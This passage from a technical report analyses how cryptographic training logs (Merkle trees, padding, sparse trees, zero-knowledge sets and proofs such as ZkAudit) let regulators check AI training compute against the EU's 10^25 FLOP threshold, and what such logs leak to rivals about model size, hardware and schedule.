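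A regulator also needs the log's size to draw a fair random sample of entries. Salting doesn't hide the size, because it changes the hashes but not the number of entries. Karamuk and colleagues' NoCherry, which salts every item, discloses the number of items before the owner opens any.

### What one leaf stands for

The meaning of the tree size, n, depends on what the developer puts in each leaf:

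| One leaf per | n is the number of | To estimate the amount of training, an observer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Documents in the dataset | Average length, and how often the developer used each document |
| Batch or step | Updates to the weights | Tokens per batch |
| Checkpoint | Saved states | Steps between checkpoints, and tokens per batch |
| Restart | Interruptions | Length of the run, and the failure rate of similar chips |
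| Weight | Parameters in the model | Number of training tokens |

The size of a data manifest is a poor guide to how long a model trained, because developers can use part of a dataset or repeat it. *UberWeb* (2026) describes a multilingual dataset of 20 trillion tokens, but its compute comparison includes two models from the data company DatologyAI that each trained on 1 trillion.

An observer who knows the interval between checkpoints can use their count to estimate the number of training steps. For example, 500 intervals of 2,000 steps make a million steps. *OVIG* publishes the number of steps and the interval before training starts, so its tree sizes disclose nothing new.

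An outsider can infer something about the hardware from a count of restarts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its openly released models, lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one for every 2,100 days of GPU time. A rival who saw twice as many in another company's log over the same period might guess that its cluster was twice as large, although less reliable equipment could produce the same count.

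The design by Peigné and colleagues uses one leaf per weight, so n is the model's parameter count. Even if n is withheld, an ordinary inclusion proof for an early weight of a 405-billion-parameter model would have 39 hashes, which places the count between 275 and 550 billion.

### Total compute from one opened batch

The following example is simplified. Suppose a developer logs one entry per batch and the log has 975,000 entries. The regulator opens one of them, which states that the batch contained 16 million tokens. If every batch had the same size and the model has 405 billion parameters, the regulator can calculate the compute for the whole run:

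```
975,000 batches × 16 million tokens per batch = 15.6 trillion tokens
6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
```

The formula in the second line is the standard estimate, which *UberWeb* also uses. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines contain an example with the same arithmetic, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

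The inputs match Meta's figures for its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One opening and one count are therefore enough to show that the run used almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The parameter count comes from outside the log. Meta published its count, but other developers may keep theirs secret. An observer can also use the formula to calculate the parameter count. If a developer announces 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the log shows that the model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 406 billion parameters.

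An observer who knows only the number of tokens can still guess the model's size. Meta's experiments suggested that the best use of its computing budget would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Applying that ratio to 15.6 trillion tokens gives 379 billion parameters, which is 6% too low. But developers often train small models for far longer than this ratio suggests. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the same method would give a guess more than 200 times too high.

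For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter count in the formula is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Peigné and colleagues put Kimi K2 at about a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion per token. Using the total would overestimate its compute about thirtyfold.

### When the batch size changes

Meta's real log would not have had 975,000 entries, because the batch size changed during training. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch, doubled this after 252 million tokens, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion. Dividing the tokens in each period by the batch size gives:

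| Tokens per batch | Tokens in this period | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 252 million | 63 |
| 8 million | 2.87 trillion | about 358,700 |
| 16 million | 12.73 trillion | about 795,600 |
| Total | 15.6 trillion | about 1,154,400 |

This total fits the learning-rate schedule in Meta's report, which covers 1.2 million steps. (Meta rounds its batch sizes. Its table of hardware configurations implies 16,777,216 tokens for the largest batch, so the true number of batches would be about 5% lower.)

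A regulator who assumed a constant batch size would get a different answer depending on which entry it opened:

- A batch of 16 million tokens would give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 18% too high.
- A batch of 8 million tokens would give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 41% too low.
- One of the first 63 batches would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the EU's threshold.

More openings quickly reduce the error. With 300 random openings, the regulator would see the batch size double between two opened entries about 7,700 positions apart on average. The regulator wouldn't know exactly where the change happened, which would leave about 61 billion tokens in doubt, or 0.4% of the total. An outsider with a single leaked opening couldn't make this correction.

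### Counting layers from published roots

The number of roots can reveal the model's architecture. In the main description by Peigné and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B has 756 roots per step, six for each layer. Anyone who knows this format can divide 756 by six to get 126 layers after the first step, without any opening.

The number of layers gives a rough idea of the model's size. Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but another company might build a wider model with fewer layers.

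Also publishing each tree's size, as a certificate log does, would reveal much more. In an example by Peigné and colleagues, a layer processes 2,048 tokens at a time, and the tree over its input has one leaf per number, for a total of 33,554,432 leaves. Dividing by 2,048 gives the model's width, 16,384. The tree over the attention mechanism's queries has 16 times as many leaves as the tree over its keys, which shows that the model shares each set of keys among 16 sets of queries to save memory.

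A common rule of thumb puts the parameter count at 12 × layers × width². For 126 layers and a width of 16,384, this gives 406 billion. The rule is less accurate for Meta's smaller models, giving 64 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6.4 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model. An observer with these tree sizes could therefore estimate a run's compute even if the developer never disclosed the parameter count. Peigné and colleagues describe publishing only the roots, and a developer who follows their design should leave out the tree sizes.

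### Who already has this information?

Peigné and colleagues concede that the layer count and approximate scale leak, but say both are "already disclosed under the regulatory regimes this work serves".

This is largely right for the regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's summary, says the AI Act requires developers to document their models' architecture and parameters. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists parameter count, dataset size and training compute among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must also report its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

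But the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies a voluntary code of practice, says that the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) gets the documented information only on request, and that each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The form also accepts approximate figures. The copy published by the compliance company Dastra asks for the amount of training data to at least one significant figure in one place and at least two in another, so a developer could report 15.6 trillion tokens as 20 trillion or 16 trillion. The log would give the regulator a more exact figure, which the developer couldn't later change without being noticed.

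The reply doesn't work for the public, because the form marks its items for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model, and has no category for the public. A developer that publishes six roots per layer would give its rivals information that the law allows it to give regulators in confidence. This would have done Meta little harm, since it published the number of layers itself. It would do more harm to a company that keeps its architecture secret, whose rivals would learn the number of layers months before the model's release.

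The formal appendix by Peigné and colleagues uses a single hash per step, which avoids this leak, but the number of steps and the training schedule are still public.

### What dated roots add

A certificate log regularly signs its latest root together with the tree size and the time in milliseconds. If an AI developer published signed statements like these during training, anyone could plot the run's progress.

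The log's growth between two dates shows how fast the developer is training. Meta reports a speed of 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs. At that speed, a log with one entry per 16-million-token batch would grow by about 14,500 entries a day. An observer who knew the model and batch sizes could calculate from this growth that the developer was using about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second. Meta's GPUs achieved between 380 and 430 trillion operations per second, depending on the configuration, so an observer who assumed similar chips and efficiency would estimate between 15,200 and 17,200 GPUs.

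The same statements show when a run passes a legal threshold. In the simplified example, the total passes 10^25 FLOP at entry 257,202, on about the eighteenth day. The regulator could use that date to check whether the developer notified the Commission within two weeks.

Changes in how fast a log grows can reveal parts of the training method. When Meta doubled the batch size to 16 million tokens, each batch would have taken about twice as long on the same hardware, so a log would have grown half as fast. An outsider might mistake this for the loss of half the chips. A smaller slowdown could indicate the later stage when Meta trained on much longer texts and the speed per GPU fell from 400 to 380 trillion operations per second.

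Tree sizes also reveal pauses. Laurie and colleagues require a certificate log that receives no new entries to keep signing the same root with a new timestamp. Two statements with the same root and size therefore show that the developer added nothing in between. Daily statements would hide most interruptions. Meta had eight or nine a day and still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so they were short on average. Hourly statements would show any stop that lasted a few hours.

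Hourly statements might also help reveal the data centre's location. Meta found that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs. At about 600 batches an hour, that is 6 to 12 entries an hour. Interruptions would hide this effect on any single day, but averaging over several weeks might reveal when it was midday at the data centre, and so its approximate longitude.

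Restarts can also leave a trace in the entries. After a crash, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. An append-only log keeps the entries from the first attempt, so the repeated steps get new positions. If entry 500,000 records step 497,000, the developer has probably repeated about 3,000 steps. These repeats inflate any token total the regulator calculates from the tree size.

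A training log stops growing when the run ends. Certificate logs publish a final signed statement when they close, and if a training log did the same, rivals could infer that a new model might soon be ready for release. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the developer publishes a commitment for every step as training proceeds, so anyone watching could time each step and notice at once when the run stopped.

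### Which figures does a compute check need?

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, developers may use either but must keep records of their method.

For an architecture-based estimate, the regulator needs the parameter count and the total number of training tokens. If the log has one entry per batch, it can calculate the token total from the final tree size and enough openings to detect changes in batch size. It doesn't need the number of layers once it has the parameter count, nor does it need the training speed or the dates of pauses. It needs the number of restarts only if repeated steps distort the token total. One dated root from around the time the run passed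 the threshold is enough to check the notification deadline.

Estimating compute from hardware requires the number of GPUs, their running time and their speed. The speed is easy to get wrong. PPC Land cites a Commission example in which 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs produce 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 488 trillion operations per second per GPU. Meta's main configuration achieved 400 trillion on the same type of GPU, so using the example's speed would overstate Meta's compute by 22%.

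The speed of training and the pauses matter if the regulator suspects that the developer left training out of the log. If the cluster could have performed 6 × 10^25 operations during the run but the log accounts for only 3.8 × 10^25, the regulator can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Dated roots would help the regulator find the periods to ask about.

Peigné and colleagues use counts to make compute checks cheap. The count from their network taps exposes undeclared steps. To catch undeclared data, the auditor checks whether the data used in randomly chosen steps belongs to the committed dataset. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that checking only the compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000, while checking 500 to 1,000 complete steps would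 cost $7 million to $14 million.

To apply the threshold, a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above it. A regulator could put Llama 3.1 405B above 10^25 FLOP even if its estimate were three times too low. Exact counts matter most when a developer claims to be just below the threshold, because an 18% error in the number of tokens could then put the model on the wrong side.

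## Can the size and order of the log be hidden?

A developer can hide the size of a log by adding dummy leaves, and its order by putting entries in random or secret positions. This can work well against outsiders with little overhead. But a regulator uses the size and order to check that a log is complete, so hiding them makes the audit harder.

### Padding with dummy leaves

Suppose the developer in the simplified example adds 73,576 dummies to its log of 975,000 batches. The tree then has 2^20 leaves (1,048,576), about 7.5% more than before. Every inclusion proof now has 20 hashes, so its length no longer depends on the entry's position.

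If the developer always pads its logs to the next power of two, an observer can still conclude that this log has between 524,289 and 1,048,576 real entries. At 16 million tokens per batch and 405 billion parameters, the run took between 2.0 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the lower figure is twice the EU's threshold, so the padding hides the exact compute but not the model's legal category.

To hide more, the developer can pad every log to 2^24 leaves. This log then needs 15.8 million dummies, and the tree has about 17 times as many leaves as the log has entries. An outsider can infer from the tree's size only that the log has at most 16.8 million entries. Short runs need the same padding, because otherwise the choice of 2^24 would indicate a long run. The hashes take up about a gigabyte, which is manageable for a log, but a manifest of a billion items, padded by the same factor, would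 need over a terabyte.

Padding the finished tree doesn't hide how fast the log grew if the developer published roots during training. To hide that, the developer can add a fixed number of leaves every hour. The example log grows by about 600 entries an hour, so the developer could add 1,000 leaves an hour, about 400 of them dummies. After 67 days the tree would have 1.6 million leaves. Outsiders could see how long the run lasted, but not its speed or its pauses.

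### Why dummies must look like real leaves

The easiest dummy is the hash of an empty entry, but anyone can recognise it. An observer can also compute the hash of any subtree that contains only such dummies:

```
D0 = H(0x00)
D1 = H(0x01 || D0 || D0)
D2 = H(0x01 || D1 || D1)   and so on
```

In the log padded to 2^20 leaves, the last 65,536 leaves form a subtree of dummies. That subtree's hash appears in the proof for every real entry from position 917,504 onwards, and a random sample of 300 real entries would include about 18 such entries. The proof for the last real entry reveals the exact number of real entries, because every sibling on its right covers only dummies.

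Secret salts make dummy leaves look like real ones. If real leaves have the form H(tag || s || H(entry)), a dummy can be H(tag || s || H("dummy")) with its own secret salt, and both look like random numbers. In *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, a mailing-list discussion of key directories, Perrin (2015) quotes the general rule that dummy users work as long as nobody can distinguish them from real ones.

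The developer also has to scatter the dummies among the real entries. If the dummies all came after the real entries, someone with 300 random openings of real entries could estimate the number of real entries from the highest position among those openings, which would on average be only about 3,200 short of the last real entry. The developer has to leave step numbers out of the entries too, because the highest step number would allow the same estimate.

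### Sparse trees

A sparse tree can hide the log's size without a dummy in every empty place, which would be infeasible for a trillion places. Its height is fixed, most of its places are empty, and a single padding node stands in for each empty subtree. In *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020) proposed such a tree, called DAPOL, for companies such as cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange could use it to prove how much it owes its customers in total without revealing how many it has. They suggest a height of 40, which gives 1.1 trillion places, so that the exchange never has to enlarge the tree and thereby reveal its growth.

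The number of padding nodes depends on where the records are. For 2^m records in a tree of height H, Chalkias and colleagues give these limits:

```
records side by side:     H - m
records evenly spread:    (H - m) · 2^m
```

With 2^20 records and a height of 40, the tree needs between 20 and about 21 million padding nodes. Random placement comes close to the upper limit, at about 19 million for the 975,000-entry log:

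| Tree | Dummies or padding nodes | Space for all hashes | Size of one proof | Real entries, judging by tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | None | 62 megabytes | Up to 640 bytes | Exactly 975,000 |
| Filled to 2^20 | 73,576 | 67 megabytes | 640 bytes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| Filled to 2^24 | 15.8 million | 1.1 gigabytes | 768 bytes | At most 16.8 million |
| Sparse, height 40 | About 19 million | 1.3 gigabytes | 1,280 bytes | At most 1.1 trillion |

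The sparse tree therefore hides far more than the one filled to 2^24, for about the same storage. But its padding nodes must also look like the hashes of real subtrees. With 975,000 randomly placed entries, about 20 of the 40 siblings in a proof cover real entries and the rest are empty. An observer who could recognise the empty ones could count the others and estimate that the log has around 2^20 entries. Another post in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution* describes this leak in CONIKS, a directory of encryption keys for messaging, where repeated lookups reveal the number of users. Lecture slides from Stanford explain that dummy entries in CONIKS let users learn only an upper bound on that number.

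### DAPOL+

Yan Ji and Konstantinos Chalkias published an improved version, DAPOL+, in 2021. In *Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities*, Falzon, Elkhiyaoui and colleagues say that the original padding strategy is flawed and that DAPOL+ fixes it but makes the proofs longer.

According to silversixpence-crypto's *Spec for dapol codebase*, which documents an open-source implementation, every leaf consists of a salted hash and a Pedersen commitment. Padding nodes have the same form, but commit to zero:

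```
customer:   H("leaf" || ID || s)       g^amount · h^b
padding:    H("pad" || position || s)    g^0 · h^b
```

Each inner node contains the product of its children's commitments, so the root contains a commitment to the total. The company publishes only the root's hash and commitment, then opens the commitment to prove the total. The padding adds nothing to the total, so the company can prove an exact sum without revealing the number of customers.

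A developer could use the same kind of tree for the FLOP counts of its batches. The regulator would learn the total compute but not the number of batches, which the list of Pedersen commitments described earlier would reveal. However, in DAPOL+, a company that leaves out balances risks a complaint from the customers who check for them, and training batches have no customers to make this check. The tree suits a data manifest better, because publishers could check that the developer listed the articles they licensed to it.

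The company also has to change its public salts for every new tree. If it didn't, a customer's random value b would stay the same, and anyone with the old and new commitments could divide one by the other. The result would be g raised to the change in the balance, which is usually small enough to guess. A developer that published a new tree every day with the same salts could leak the changes in its log in the same way.

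The implementation needs about 300 gigabytes of memory for 100 million customers at a tree height of around 32, although it can store fewer nodes and recompute the others when needed. The proofs grow with the height, and each must also show that no hidden amount is negative. Falzon and colleagues shorten the path by giving each node many children instead of two. With 256 children per node, a tree with 2^256 places has 32 levels instead of 256.

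### Decoys and shuffled lists

Sometimes whether a particular kind of record exists matters more than the number of records. In *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, the SD-JWT credential standard, Fett, Yasuda and Campbell give the example of a membership number that appears only in members' credentials. The field's presence would reveal membership even if the number itself were hidden. They recommend adding a decoy, the hash of a random number, to non-members' credentials.

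One of their sample credentials has six hidden personal fields and an address with four. The issuer adds two decoys to the first list and four to the second, so a verifier sees eight hashes in each. Every decoy makes the credential larger. A developer whose log has a separate branch for safety incidents could use the same method by always including that branch and filling it with decoys if there were no incidents.

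The standard also requires issuers to hide the original order of named fields, for example by sorting their hashes. Because the hashes are salted, sorting them amounts to shuffling the fields. Items in a list, such as several nationalities, keep their positions.

Sorting a training log's leaves by their salted hashes would mix real entries with dummies and hide when the developer recorded each one. The developer doesn't need to store the new order, because it can sort the leaves again. But it can influence the order by trying different salts, and it can't sort the whole log until training ends, so until then it would have no root that commits it to the early entries. It could instead shuffle each day's entries separately and publish a root every evening, in which case an opened entry's position would reveal only the day it was recorded.

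### Secret placement

Key transparency systems, which let messaging users check each other's encryption keys, can use a verifiable random function to place each entry. For a training log, the developer could compute the function's output for the step number and use the first 40 bits as the entry's place in a sparse tree. The developer can't choose the place, because it can prove only one output correct for each input. Outsiders can't work backwards from a place to a step number. The sibling hashes in a proof cover randomly chosen entries instead of those recorded just before or after.

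Two entries may be assigned the same place in the tree. Chalkias and colleagues point out that moving one of them reveals that the tree contains another entry. For 975,000 entries in a tree of height 40, the chance of at least one such collision is about 35%. A height of 64 reduces the chance to about one in 39 million but adds 24 hashes to every proof.

Hiding entries' positions makes it harder to show that the log only ever grew. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2025) solves this with two trees. The entries are stored in a prefix tree, where the bits of an entry's search key determine its position. Whenever the prefix tree changes, the operator adds its new root and the time to a chronological tree. Users remember the exact size of the chronological tree, so the number of updates stays public. A developer that updated the prefix tree once a day would reveal the number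 of days rather than the number of batches. The standard is still being developed, and *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) was a draft in June 2026.

If entries keep the same places from one update to the next, an observer can compare proofs from different days to see which parts of the tree changed. The operator can prevent this by giving all entries new random places at each update, but Perrin notes that this requires rebuilding the whole tree.

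### Signing every entry separately

Kundu and Bertino wanted readers to be able to check part of a record without receiving any hashes of the hidden parts. In their scheme, the owner signs every node separately. In a simplified version for a log, the owner gives the entries random numbers in increasing order, then signs each entry together with its number and an identifier for the whole log:

```
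entry     d0     d1     d2     d3     d4     d5     d6
number    4.1    9.7    15.2   31.8   33.0   58.6   71.3
```

A reader who receives d1 and d3 checks the two signatures and sees that d1's number, 9.7, is smaller than d3's, 31.8, so d1 came first. The reader can't tell whether any entries lie between them or how many entries the log has. For records with branches, each node gets two numbers, which also let the reader check which nodes are parents of which.

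This scheme needs 975,000 signatures for the example log, whereas a Merkle tree needs only one, on its root. At a typical 64 bytes each, the signatures would take up 62 megabytes. Kundu and Bertino found that preparing a tree of 65,535 nodes took about 0.1 seconds longer than with Merkle hashing, but that readers could check their parts faster. The preparation time appears to include the hashing but not the signatures. A reader who receives many entries can get one combined signature for all of them.

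One of Kundu and Bertino's methods reveals an entry's approximate position, although they offer a proof that the numbers reveal nothing about hidden nodes. The owner computes each number by adding a random amount to the previous one. If the amounts are between 0 and 1, the 500,000th entry gets a number that is typically within about 200 of 250,000, so anyone who knows the range of the amounts can estimate the entry's position from its number. Another method, sorting a list of random numbers, hides the count better, but a number from the middle of the range still belongs to an entry from around the middle of the run.

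A more serious problem for a regulator is that the scheme relies on an honest owner. An AI developer could sign a new entry years later, numbered between two old ones, and the regulator would have no root that excludes it. Kundu and Bertino describe such insertions as a feature, because readers can't tell that the record has changed.

### Zero-knowledge sets

Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian introduced zero-knowledge sets in 2003. The owner of a set publishes a short commitment that binds them to its contents, and can later prove whether any given item is in the set. The proof reveals nothing else about the set, not even an upper limit on its size.

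The owner stores the set in a tall sparse tree, for example with 256 levels, in which every possible item has its own place. Instead of hashes, the nodes are algebraic commitments related to Pedersen's. At the top of each empty subtree, the owner puts a special commitment that it can later open to any contents. If someone asks about an item in that subtree, the owner creates the missing path, down to a leaf marked "absent". The owner can't use a special commitment to add an item later, because a proof that an item is present requires an ordinary commitment at every level.

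With 975,000 items and 256 levels, the owner would have to compute around 230 million ordinary commitments and a similar number of special ones, each much slower to compute than a hash. A proof would be tens of kilobytes instead of 640 bytes.

A regulator could ask whether a manifest contains a certain book and get a reliable answer that exposes no other item. But the regulator couldn't draw a random sample, because it wouldn't know which items the manifest contains.

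### Checking that a hidden log is complete

Shuffling prevents several checks that depend on order. The regulator can no longer pick two neighbouring entries and check that the running total of FLOP rises by the right amount, or that no step is missing between them. Secret placement partly restores these checks, because the regulator can ask for steps 417,302 and 417,303 by number and confirm that each is in its proper place.

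But a regulator who can ask for any step number can find the last one with a short search. McMillion and Linker use this kind of search to find the newest version of a user's key. It checks versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is missing, then repeatedly halves the remaining range. In the example log, the regulator could find the last step, number 974,999, with 40 questions. The same search would reveal the size of a zero-knowledge set of step numbers.

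Padding can also let a developer hide falsified entries if the dummies are plain random numbers, like the decoys in SD-JWT. Nobody can open such a dummy, so if the regulator selects a falsified entry, the developer can call it a dummy and refuse to open it. If the regulator knows only that at least half the leaves are real, even refusals for half the sample would look plausible, so a developer that falsified 10% of its leaves could pass off every one the regulator selected as a dummy.

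Salted dummies of the form H(tag || s || H("dummy")) prevent this, because the developer can open them and binding prevents it from opening a real entry as a dummy. The regulator can then insist that the developer open every selected leaf. But the share of dummies in the sample reveals the count again:

| Tree | Real entries in a sample of 300 leaves | Estimated size of the log, at 95% confidence |
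|---|---|---|
| Filled to 2^20 | About 279 | 945,000 to 1,005,000 |
| Filled to 2^24 | About 17 | 530,000 to 1.4 million |

The larger tree hides the count better, but the regulator sees only 17 real entries. To see 300, it would have to select about 5,200 leaves, which would narrow its estimate of the count to within about 11%. Opening all the dummies would reveal the exact count.

Sampling from a sparse tree also reveals the log's approximate size. Chalkias and colleagues suggest that when an auditor picks an empty place, the company should open the nearest real leaf and the padding nodes that prove it is the nearest. In a fuller tree, that leaf is usually closer to the place the auditor picked, so after 300 such answers an auditor could estimate the number of records to within about 11%.

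Opening the dummy leaves doesn't prove that the developer logged everything, because it could have used a dummy in place of an undeclared step's record from the start. An outside count, such as one from a network tap, would expose the missing record in an unpadded log, but the regulator can't make that comparison if padding hides the number of real leaves.

As a compromise, the developer could hide the count from the public but not from the regulator. It could generate the dummies' salts from a separate key and give the regulator that key and a list of the dummies' positions. The regulator could then recompute all 73,576 dummies and compare the number of remaining entries with its outside count. Anyone who stole the key, the list and the hashes could also work out the real count.

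To hide the number of leaves from the regulator as well, the developer would have to prove facts about the whole log, such as its total compute, without opening its leaves. DAPOL+ already allows this for a simple sum, and zero-knowledge proofs can extend the approach to other checks.

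## Can zero-knowledge proofs replace opened entries?

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace opened entries for many questions. A developer can prove that a log entry meets some condition without showing the entry, its position or any sibling hash. The regulator then learns the answer, plus whatever the developer published along the way. Proofs about a log's contents already take little compute. Proving that the training described in the log took place takes far more, and nobody has yet done so for the full training run of a large language model.

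### Proving membership without showing the entry

To check d3 in the seven-leaf tree, a regulator normally hashes the entry, combines the result with c, g and l in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. The developer can instead run this check itself on private inputs and prove that it passed. It first rewrites the check as equations. If v is the current node's hash, u is its sibling, and b is 1 when the sibling goes on the left, each level of the tree adds these:

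```
b · (1 - b) = 0
left   = v + b · (u - v)
right  = u + b · (v - u)
parent = H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the next two put the hashes in the correct order. For d3, the values of b from the bottom up are 1, 1 and 0. The entry, its salt, the siblings and the values of b all stay private. Only the root is public, and the last parent has to equal it. (The developer should pad the tree to eight leaves, so that the length of the path doesn't single out d6.)

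A proof system turns these equations into a claim about polynomials. The developer commits to polynomials that encode its private values, and the verifier checks an equation between them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at most at D points, so a false claim almost certainly fails when the point is chosen from around 2^255 possibilities. The developer also mixes random terms into the polynomials so their values at the checked point reveal nothing about the entry.

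A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who lacked the private inputs but could choose the random challenges in advance could convincingly imitate everything the verifier sees. The verifier can't learn anything about the entry from the transcript, because someone could have made a convincing one without the entry.

A proof that the developer knows some entry under the root shows little by itself, so the developer also proves a condition on that entry, such as that its licence is on the permitted list. If the regulator draws a random sample, the proof must also show that the entry is at the chosen position, which makes the index public. The index can stay hidden for other questions, such as whether every item in a training batch came from the committed dataset. In a padded log, the condition can be that the leaf is either a dummy or a valid entry, so sampling no longer reveals the share of dummies.

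The amount of computation depends on the hash function. A proof system has to enforce a set of equations, called constraints. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a path of 30 hashes takes about 1,500 constraints with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. (They also estimate about 75 constraints for a single Poseidon hash, which would make the total 2,250.) SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints per 64-byte block. An inner node under the Certificate Transparency rules fills two blocks, so a path of 20 hashes takes about 300,000 constraints. Peigné and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, at which rate the 20-hash path would take about 0.3 seconds.

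At this speed, a developer could rebuild the whole tree inside one proof. With SHA-256, each inner node takes two blocks. Each salted leaf takes three or four, because the developer hashes the short entry, then hashes the result with the salt. A log padded to 2^20 leaves needs 5.2 to 6.3 million blocks, which would take one GPU about 11 to 13 hours. Poseidon would cut this to a few minutes, but the developer has to choose the hash function before training because the tree can't be changed afterwards. The proof could show that the recorded FLOP counts add up to less than 10^25 and that no step number is missing. It would cover every entry instead of a sample, and it wouldn't reveal the number of real entries.

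### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system for answering audit questions this way. In the first stage, the developer commits to its dataset and uses public random numbers to set the order of the training examples. It then proves, one batch at a time, that it trained the model on those examples, and commits to the final weights. In the second stage, a user sends a question as a program F that takes the data and weights as input. The developer publishes the output of F with a proof that it ran F on the committed data and weights.

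One audit checked whether a training set contained a copyrighted picture. The proof showed that the visual features of every training image differed from those of the rights holder's picture. This comparison can find altered copies, whose hashes would be completely different from the original's. The audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about ten cents per image.

The models were small. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer had to train with rounded numbers, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

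ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. The developer also posts a separate commitment for every training item, so anyone can count the items. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume that these commitments are hiding, but suggest that publishing hashes of the data would be enough in practice. Without salts, anyone could test a guess at any item by hashing the guess and comparing it with the published hashes.

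### Public and private sampling

The fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues lets the developer choose how much to hide. In public sampling, a published seed determines which examples go into each batch. The verifier recomputes their positions and checks an ordinary inclusion proof for each one. In private sampling, the examples are selected inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns only that each example belongs to the committed dataset.

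Quotas work in both modes. The developer proves an inequality for each pass through the data:

```
sum over all steps t of (M · e_t)  ≤  q
```

Here e_t is a list with a 1 for every example used in step t, M assigns examples to categories such as "medical" or "Chinese", and q contains the quotas. The counts stay in commitments, and the developer can open one if an auditor asks, for instance, how much medical text it used.

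Outsiders can't check privately sampled training by repeating it, because they don't know which examples were in each batch. Akgül and colleagues therefore suggest mixing private and public passes, for example by making every tenth pass public. This could undo much of the protection, because a public pass over the whole dataset would reveal the leaf hash of every example. The leaves are unsalted, so the verifier could then test guesses about examples from the private passes as well.

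Proofs can also leak information through timing if some batches take longer to prove than others. To prevent this, Akgül and colleagues padded the proving time to a fixed length in some runs.

Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. At that speed, proving one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 15 to 27 hours. The system reduces computation by training only small matrices added to a frozen model, a common method called LoRA.

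### Keeping total compute under a declared limit

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, each proof about a training step updates a running FLOP counter and checks it against the limit that the developer declared before training:

```
F(t) = F(t-1) + FLOP of step t
F(t) ≤ declared limit
```

The program that checks each training step calculates the step's FLOP from the developer's private description of the training procedure. In the simplified Llama 3.1 405B example, each batch adds 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP to a counter. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the developer could not produce a valid proof from step 257,202 onwards. Updating the counter adds very little to the proof, under 100 constraints per step.

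The counter is public, so it reveals more than whether the run stayed below the limit. Anyone can subtract each value from the next to get the compute per step, and anyone who also knows the batch size can calculate the number of parameters. The developer could avoid this by keeping the counter in a commitment, as Akgül and colleagues do with their quotas, and proving only that the counter is below the limit.

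The counter is accurate only if the developer trained the model it described. To check this, the auditor picks random steps from the committed record. The developer repeats each step on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate numbers into the proof as private inputs. The proof shows that every number has a valid path to a published root, then repeats the arithmetic for randomly chosen results. If the developer had trained a wider model than the one it described, its tree of initial weights would have a different shape, and checking one weight would expose the difference.

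Checking the arithmetic takes far more constraints than checking the Merkle paths. One entry of a typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B takes 16,384 multiplications and additions. Checking these takes about 1.5 million constraints, a thousand times more than checking the path that ties the result to its root. Checking the whole product would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints.

Freivalds' algorithm would avoid most of this work if GPUs used exact arithmetic. To check that C = A · B, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether A · (B · r) equals C · r. But GPUs round after each operation, and the two sides of the test round at different points, so even an honestly computed result would fail. Earlier proof systems avoided the problem by converting models to whole numbers, but their proofs cover a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

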